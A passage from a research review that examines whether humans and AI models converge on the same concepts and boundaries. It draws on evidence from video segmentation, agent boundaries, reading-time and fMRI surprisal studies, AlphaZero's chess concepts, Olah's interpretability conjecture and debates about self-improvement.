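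The comparison somewhat favours SpelkeNet, because the researchers had removed regions that do not fit Spelke's definition, such as walls and kitchen sinks, and SAM2 was partly doing a different task. SpelkeNet also lost its lead in overlap when it had to find every object without being given a point. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for boundaries that do not depend on human labels. Infants and a video model learn in very different ways, yet both can pick out units that move together. Although people chose the videos, they did not decide which things move together when pushed.

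A motion boundary still depends on what is pushed. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom object in a stack, the region inside the boundary included everything resting on that object. A robot clearing a table moves a plate and its food as one unit if it lifts the plate, but moves the food separately if it picks up only the food. Similarly, pulling a leash moves both the leash and the dog, but when the dog wags its tail, only the tail moves.

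### Persons, animals and organisations

Agents are a harder case because their parts may not be in one place. A company can include offices in several countries, and a shepherd with a dog may act as a single unit. Few studies have directly tested whether different learners draw the same boundaries around agents. None of the studies below compares where people and separately trained models draw the boundaries of a person, an animal or an organisation.

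The closest experiments test what people expect agents to do, but they specify the agents in advance, so they don't test which things people think make up an agent. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched animations and judged the agents' goals and relationships. The average answers of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), people and eight vision-language models predicted what an animate or inanimate thing would do next. In the two conditions, with 100 people in each, 75 and 81 people answered correctly.

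The theoretical paper *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers one possible criterion by defining agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. A dog that sits for treats would stop if sitting no longer earned any, whereas a leash would hang the same way whatever its effects. In principle, an experimenter could use this definition to test whether something is an agent.

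Another approach is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of elements that carries all the influence between a system's inside and its surroundings. Given the state of the blanket, inside and outside are independent, much as in the mediation condition. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm that labels each element as inside, boundary or environment and can revise the labels as matter moves in and out. The paper's tests used systems much simpler than a company.

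Researchers do not agree that agents have a single correct boundary. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, acknowledges that it fixed each agent's elements in advance and that this will not always be possible. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents allow many plausible boundaries, and that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the choice of boundary and causal variables. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system.

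The objection describes an unwelcome consequence of the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. An experiment would help more. Researchers could show people and models the same videos of a guide dog with its owner, or the same records of a firm and its contractors, and ask each to predict what happens after one element is removed. The predictions would reveal which elements each person or model treats as one agent.

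### How sensors, goals and scale move a boundary

The positions of the six animals could come from two attributes with different weights:

position = w₁ × (can fly) + w₂ × (has feathers) + a small individual difference.

Each attribute is 1 if the animal has it and 0 if not. Model A has w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 17, which puts the first bat at 3 and the first bird at 20. Model B has w₁ = 17 and w₂ = 3, which puts them at 17 and 20. Both models represent the same two attributes, as in Bangachev and colleagues' account, but the weights determine whether the bats are grouped with the rodents or the birds.

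Sensors affect the weights by determining which attributes a learner can detect. A microphone that picks up wingbeats reveals flight but not feathers. Two dogs of one breed look almost the same in a photograph, so a model trained on still images may merge them, whereas one trained on video can learn that they move separately.

Goals determine which attributes are worth attending to, so two people can group the same animal differently without either being wrong about it. Someone sealing a roof has reason to group bats with birds, and a vet concerned about rabies, which affects mammals, has reason to group them with rodents.

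The choice of scale changes the number of groups, and with three groups, models A and B agree completely. Scale also determines whether a point on a cat's ear belongs to the ear or the cat. Two learners with identical knowledge could choose different scales because one is a vet and the other is looking for a lost pet.

Some boundaries hardly move under any of these changes. If we add two boats that differ from all the animals on twenty further attributes, each with a weight of at least 3, the boats are at least 60 away from every animal in both models, and the best division into two groups separates animals from boats in each. Changing the weight of flight or feathers no longer matters much, because no single attribute decides the result. This may be why broad categories such as animals and food recur across vision models while learners still differ in which smaller groups they combine.

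On this account, learners should agree on a boundary when many attributes change together across it, and disagree more when it depends on one or two. Fur, warmth, movement and smell all stop at about the same place along most of a dog's outline, so learners should largely agree on it. An organisation's boundary more often depends on one or two attributes. A contractor may share a firm's offices and work but not its payroll, so a customer and a tax inspector can reasonably count different people as part of the firm.

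## Projecting the trend to learners that exceed people

A learner that exceeds people may detect attributes they miss or weigh familiar ones differently, so it could draw boundaries that no person draws. Most evidence for convergence comes from models that do not clearly exceed people at the tasks involved. To extend the trend further, researchers need a way to recognise continued agreement and systems that already exceed people at some task.

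### Three possible outcomes

Learners that become more capable than people might keep the boundaries people draw between categories, refine them or replace them. Suppose people divide eight things into four dogs and four boats. A learner that keeps the boundary forms the same two groups. One that refines it might form four pairs, such as two herding dogs or two sailing boats, without mixing dogs with boats. One that replaces it might pair each dog with a boat that shares an attribute people ignore.

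| Outcome | Agreement with people on broad categories | Agreement with people on finer distinctions | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Refine | Holds | Models add distinctions that people do not make | Holds |
| Replace | Falls | Falls | Holds |

If models also stopped agreeing with each other, convergence itself would have ended.

An overall similarity score is a poor way to tell refinement from replacement, because it falls in both cases. In the example, the adjusted Rand index between the learner's groups and people's groups is 1 for keeping, 0.36 for refining and −0.27 for replacing. In a real dataset, a score of 0.36 could also come from a learner that had lost some human boundaries. A more direct check is how uncertain someone who knows the learner's category would still be about the human one:

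H(human category | learner's category).

This is 0 bits for the refined pairs, since each contains only dogs or only boats, and 1 bit for the mixed pairs. A random division into pairs would give about 0.57 bits on average. Researchers need that baseline because very small groups lower the figure automatically, and a learner that put every item in its own group would score a perfect 0.

Refinement would only slightly weaken the natural abstraction hypothesis. The word "dog" would cover several of the learner's categories, and the learner could recover the human meaning by merging them. If the learner replaced the human categories instead, it could not recover that meaning by merging its own.

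### Reading times

The best-studied case in which better models become less human-like concerns reading. People spend longer on words they do not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words).

A word with a probability of 1 in 16 has a surprisal of 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers get the probabilities from a language model, then test how well surprisal predicts the time people spend on each word, usually after allowing for simpler influences such as word length.

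In early studies, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. With larger models and more training, the relationship reversed. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes earlier work on the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. These models got better at predicting reading times over the first 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, and then got worse. They were therefore most human-like in this respect after less than 1 per cent of their 300 billion tokens of training.

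### Brain imaging and whole vectors

An earlier brain-imaging test, which used few models, had found no trend in either direction, so reading times might have been a special case. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, repeated the test with 17 models from three families and two sets of fMRI recordings from the brain's language areas. In one set, 78 people listened to stories. In the other, one group of six people and another of eight read short passages.

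Surprisal from larger models predicted the responses less well for both the stories and the passages. The result for the stories is more secure, because when Lin and Schuler averaged the responses over participants, the decline remained statistically significant only for the stories.

Surprisal gives only one number per word, while a model's vectors contain far more information. Earlier studies that predicted human data from whole vectors found that larger models did better. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) reproduced this result with 25 models in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. Prediction improved with model size on three of five datasets, and the other two showed no significant trend.

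But larger models also have longer vectors. In this study they ranged from 768 to 9,216 entries, and a regression with more entries has more chances to find something that correlates with the human data. Even an untrained network can supply useful entries, because its vectors still reflect simple facts such as a word's position in the sentence. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated

contribution of training = score of the trained model − score of the same model untrained.

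They did this for the Pythia models, using vectors from four depths in each network and five datasets, for a total of 20 tests. The contribution of training shrank significantly with model size in 14 tests, and shrank but not significantly in the other six. On three datasets, it reached zero at a few billion parameters. Among untrained models from other families, with up to 66 billion parameters, larger models also predicted the human data better.

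Lin and colleagues suggest that language models and human sentence processing may be substantially mismatched, and that the mismatch grows as models get larger. Subtracting untrained models' scores from trained models' scores supports a weaker conclusion. The trained models' scores mostly kept rising with size, but their lead over untrained models shrank. If both kinds of model carry some of the same information, such as sentence position, a higher untrained score leaves less for training to add. Lin and colleagues also mention earlier work that compared models using a fixed number of units and found neither improvement nor decline with size.

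Still, larger models' higher scores are not good evidence that training has made them more like the human brain. The result resembles the plateau, and possible decline, in how well vision models match the visual cortex.

### Why larger models fit reading times worse

One explanation is that larger models are too good at predicting rare words. Suppose a story mentions that a vet diagnosed a dog with leptospirosis. A small model might give the last word a probability of 1 in 1,024 (10 bits of surprisal), while a larger one trained on a lot of veterinary text gives it 1 in 16 (4 bits). Most readers will slow down as much as 10 bits would predict, so the larger model underestimates their reading time. Earlier research found that larger models underestimate reading times in this way. Lin and Schuler suspect the same cause in brain imaging but did not test it.

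Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading times depend mainly on simple statistics about n-grams, which are short sequences of words. A bigram probability, for example, is the probability of a word given only the word before it. Their reason is that a reader's eyes usually leave a word in less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning that movement before it has fully combined the preceding words into a meaning.

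Their data fit this account. A word's overall frequency and its bigram probability predicted reading times better than probabilities based on longer sequences. During training, the Pythia models usually matched reading times most closely when their word predictions most resembled those of n-grams. But the two explanations overlap, because n-gram statistics also make rare words surprising.

The reversal is also less general than the English results suggest. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese language models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and compared the models' surprisal with the eye movements of people reading three kinds of text. The table shows how much surprisal from models late in training improved predictions of total reading time, measured as a gain in log-likelihood. The collections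 differ in size, so the gains are comparable only within a row.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models matched readers better on the novel, but on the news and encyclopedia texts they did worse beyond a certain size. Models whose predictions stayed closer to n-grams matched readers better on those two, but closeness to n-grams did not explain the novel results well. Genre could be the reason, but it is hard to tell with one collection per genre. The readers also differed, since those who read the novel were bilingual in Chinese and English.

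### What word probabilities can show about boundaries

A model's surprisal depends on what it knows as well as on how it divides up the world. In the leptospirosis example, the two models could have the same concepts of a dog and a disease, even though the larger one knows more about which diseases dogs get. Conversely, Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can give almost the same probabilities and still arrange their categories differently. Worse predictions of reading time are therefore not a sign that larger models have replaced human boundaries.

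Whole vectors contain more information about categories, but the human data they are compared with contain little. A reading time is one number per word, and the imaging studies averaged activity over large regions of the brain. Neither measure shows which things a reader treats as alike. The odd-one-out judgements that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected would be much better for tracking category boundaries as models grow.

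The reading studies undermine one assumption behind the projection, that a model becomes more human-like in every respect as it gets better at its task. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they should sometimes predict different words than people do, even if they share all our concepts. Their intermediate layers may also hold more human-like predictions. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which surprisal calculated from these layers matched human data better than surprisal from the final layer.

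### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plays chess far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so shared training data cannot explain any resemblance to human thinking. That makes it an unusually good test of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written rules for judging a position, and programmed more than a hundred others. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from the network's vectors, at every layer and at many points during training. They also ran the probes on the raw board position and on the untrained network, to check that any success came from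 what AlphaZero had learned.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. AlphaZero had come to encode, at least in part, concepts such as king safety and piece mobility. Its implied piece values also approached those that human players use.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the network's evaluation of positions from the human concepts. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) mattered early in training, and king safety, mobility and threats became important later.

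Some results also suggested divergence. As AlphaZero improved, its vectors matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely and then less closely. After about 100,000 of the million training steps, Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to predict from the later layers. A rise followed by a fall would be expected if AlphaZero were replacing human concepts with different ones. But Stockfish's formulas are programmers' approximations of human concepts, so AlphaZero could have moved away from a formula by learning a better version of the same concept. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

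Separately trained AlphaZero networks with the same design also favoured different moves, even though they all played strongly. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two strongly favoured the alternative.

AlphaZero provides evidence only about higher-level abstractions, such as king safety. Its input already divides the board into squares and the pieces into types such as pawns and bishops, so it did not have to learn what counts as an object.

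### New chess concepts taught to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has refined human concepts, strong players should be able to learn the additions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They searched for new concepts as follows:

1. Take a position, the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some lines that it considered and rejected.
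2. Find a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones.
3. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate v, and keep v only if that version then chooses better moves in new positions of the same kind.
4. Discard v unless patterns from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games can.

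In the second step, v minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to ⟨v, z⁺⟩ ≥ ⟨v, z⁻⟩ at each move,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's vectors for positions in the preferred and rejected lines. The inequality reverses when the point of a plan is to avoid something.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

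| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance that weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. Players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces, but the combination was new. The grandmaster who studied it found it useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies to which positions, because it lacks their habits about what is relevant. Such a difference would be closer to a refinement of human concepts than a replacement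 for them.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, although grandmasters do that anyway. The teachability step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts but doesn't show what share they can learn. It also can't show whether the concepts that produced no improvement were beyond the players or just badly illustrated.

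### Specialised systems as evidence

Huh and colleagues limit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, since a specialist may rely on shortcuts. AlphaZero plays only board games, so the hypothesis does not predict that it will share human concepts. AlphaZero does share many of them, which supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for people and machines that have the same narrow goal.

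The exception for specialized systems is reasonable, but it makes the Platonic hypothesis harder to test. Superhuman ability is often easiest to establish in these systems. If one of them turned out to have replaced human concepts, a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss it as too narrow to count.

Scientific models of molecules or galaxies would provide a test that chess cannot, because they can learn from measurements of things that nobody perceives directly. The habits of photographers and caption writers could not explain any agreement between such models. Scientists still choose what to measure and build the instruments, as *An Ontology of Representations* points out. Agreement also would not show whether the models refine the boundaries people draw or replace them. To find out, researchers would have to compare the models' groupings with those that chemists and astronomers use, such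 as families of compounds or types of galaxy.

### Olah's conjecture

In 2019, Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes his guess about how a model's concepts change as it becomes more capable, and Olah called the description "pretty accurate" in a comment. It has four stages:

- Very simple models are easy to understand.
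- Somewhat larger models have confused concepts, because they lack the capacity to represent the right ones.
- As models approach human ability, their concepts become clear and familiar.
- Beyond human ability, their concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

"Alien" could mean that human abstractions are refined or that they are replaced. When asked about AlphaGo Zero, a go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, Olah said he could only speculate wildly. He expected it to have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with enough effort. The grandmasters' results fit this view, which is much milder than Yudkowsky's.

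The original evidence was thin. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* supports the third stage with comparisons between image networks, such as the finding that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. It offers no measurements for the fourth. In a later comment, the AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that the pictures that most strongly activate a unit in an image network can be unrecognisable, so researchers may not know what the unit represents. The conjecture also assumes a single path from poor concepts through human ones to better ones. But concepts can vary in many ways at once, and a system might go from worse than people to better without using human concepts.

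Recent work challenges the second stage. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes versions of InceptionV1 with an improved design, the largest 300 times the size of the smallest. Their units were understandable at every size. In a small version, one unit responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate units for specific kinds. If this holds more widely, small networks have coarse concepts rather than confused ones, and these concepts become finer as networks grow. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and most of the detail comes from a single family of image networks.

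People can understand a unit even if its boundaries differ from those of their own categories. One unit in a language model responds strongly to text about the Titanic, but also weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. People would call it a Titanic unit, although their category would exclude the texts that activate it weakly.

Understanding a whole model may also get harder even if its parts stay clear. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual units in language models have short, accurate descriptions. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed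 rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore involve many more units in the larger model, and people could lose track of what it is doing even if none of its concepts were alien.

### Whether convergence limits self-improvement

Some AI safety researchers worry that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly until they far exceed people. Trask argues in November 2026 that convergence makes the worst version of this unlikely. He reasons that if different networks keep finding the same concepts, training collects concepts that already exist in the world, and the supply must be limited. He compares a self-improving AI to an oil rig, which can become more efficient at extracting oil but cannot create more of it. He expects capabilities to rise sharply at first, as companies stop paying to relearn old concepts, and then to level off once new ones run out.

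Trask's argument relies on the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues moved facts between language models. Nothing in the experiment supports his claim that 99.99 per cent of training recovers what earlier networks had already learned. The experiment also could not have detected a shortage of new concepts, because its main test left out any fact that only one of the two models could recall.

Even complete agreement between today's models would not show that few useful concepts remain to be learned. Models trained on similar text should learn similar things first, however many concepts remain. A better test would be whether each generation of models adds fewer new concepts than the last, even when it has new sources of data.

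A limited supply of concepts would not necessarily limit ability either. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero's new ideas were largely combinations of familiar ones. AlphaZero also searches possible moves before it plays, so some of its strength comes from calculation. A system with only human concepts could still surpass people by combining them better or working faster. Trask may be right that intelligence has an upper limit, but convergence does not show that the limit is near human ability.

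### Access to the strongest models

The most informative test would use general-purpose models that already exceed people in some broad field, such as mathematics. But the main comparisons between language models use open ones, because researchers need a model's internal vectors and companies do not usually provide these for their leading products.

Elie reports in *J-space, open models* that Anthropic found directions in the middle layers of one of its own closed model families that steer what the models write, but left open whether these directions transfer between models. Elie's follow-up experiments used open models, but they are weak evidence about transfer because an AI system ran most of them and wrote up the results.

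Mathematics would suit such a test because its concepts have exact definitions. Researchers could give several models the same mathematical objects and check which objects each model treats as equivalent. The models would be refining existing concepts if they agreed on how to divide a standard class into smaller ones, and replacing them if they agreed on groups that cut across the standard classes. Success at proving theorems would not be enough to show refinement or replacement, because a model might find a new proof using only concepts that mathematicians already have.
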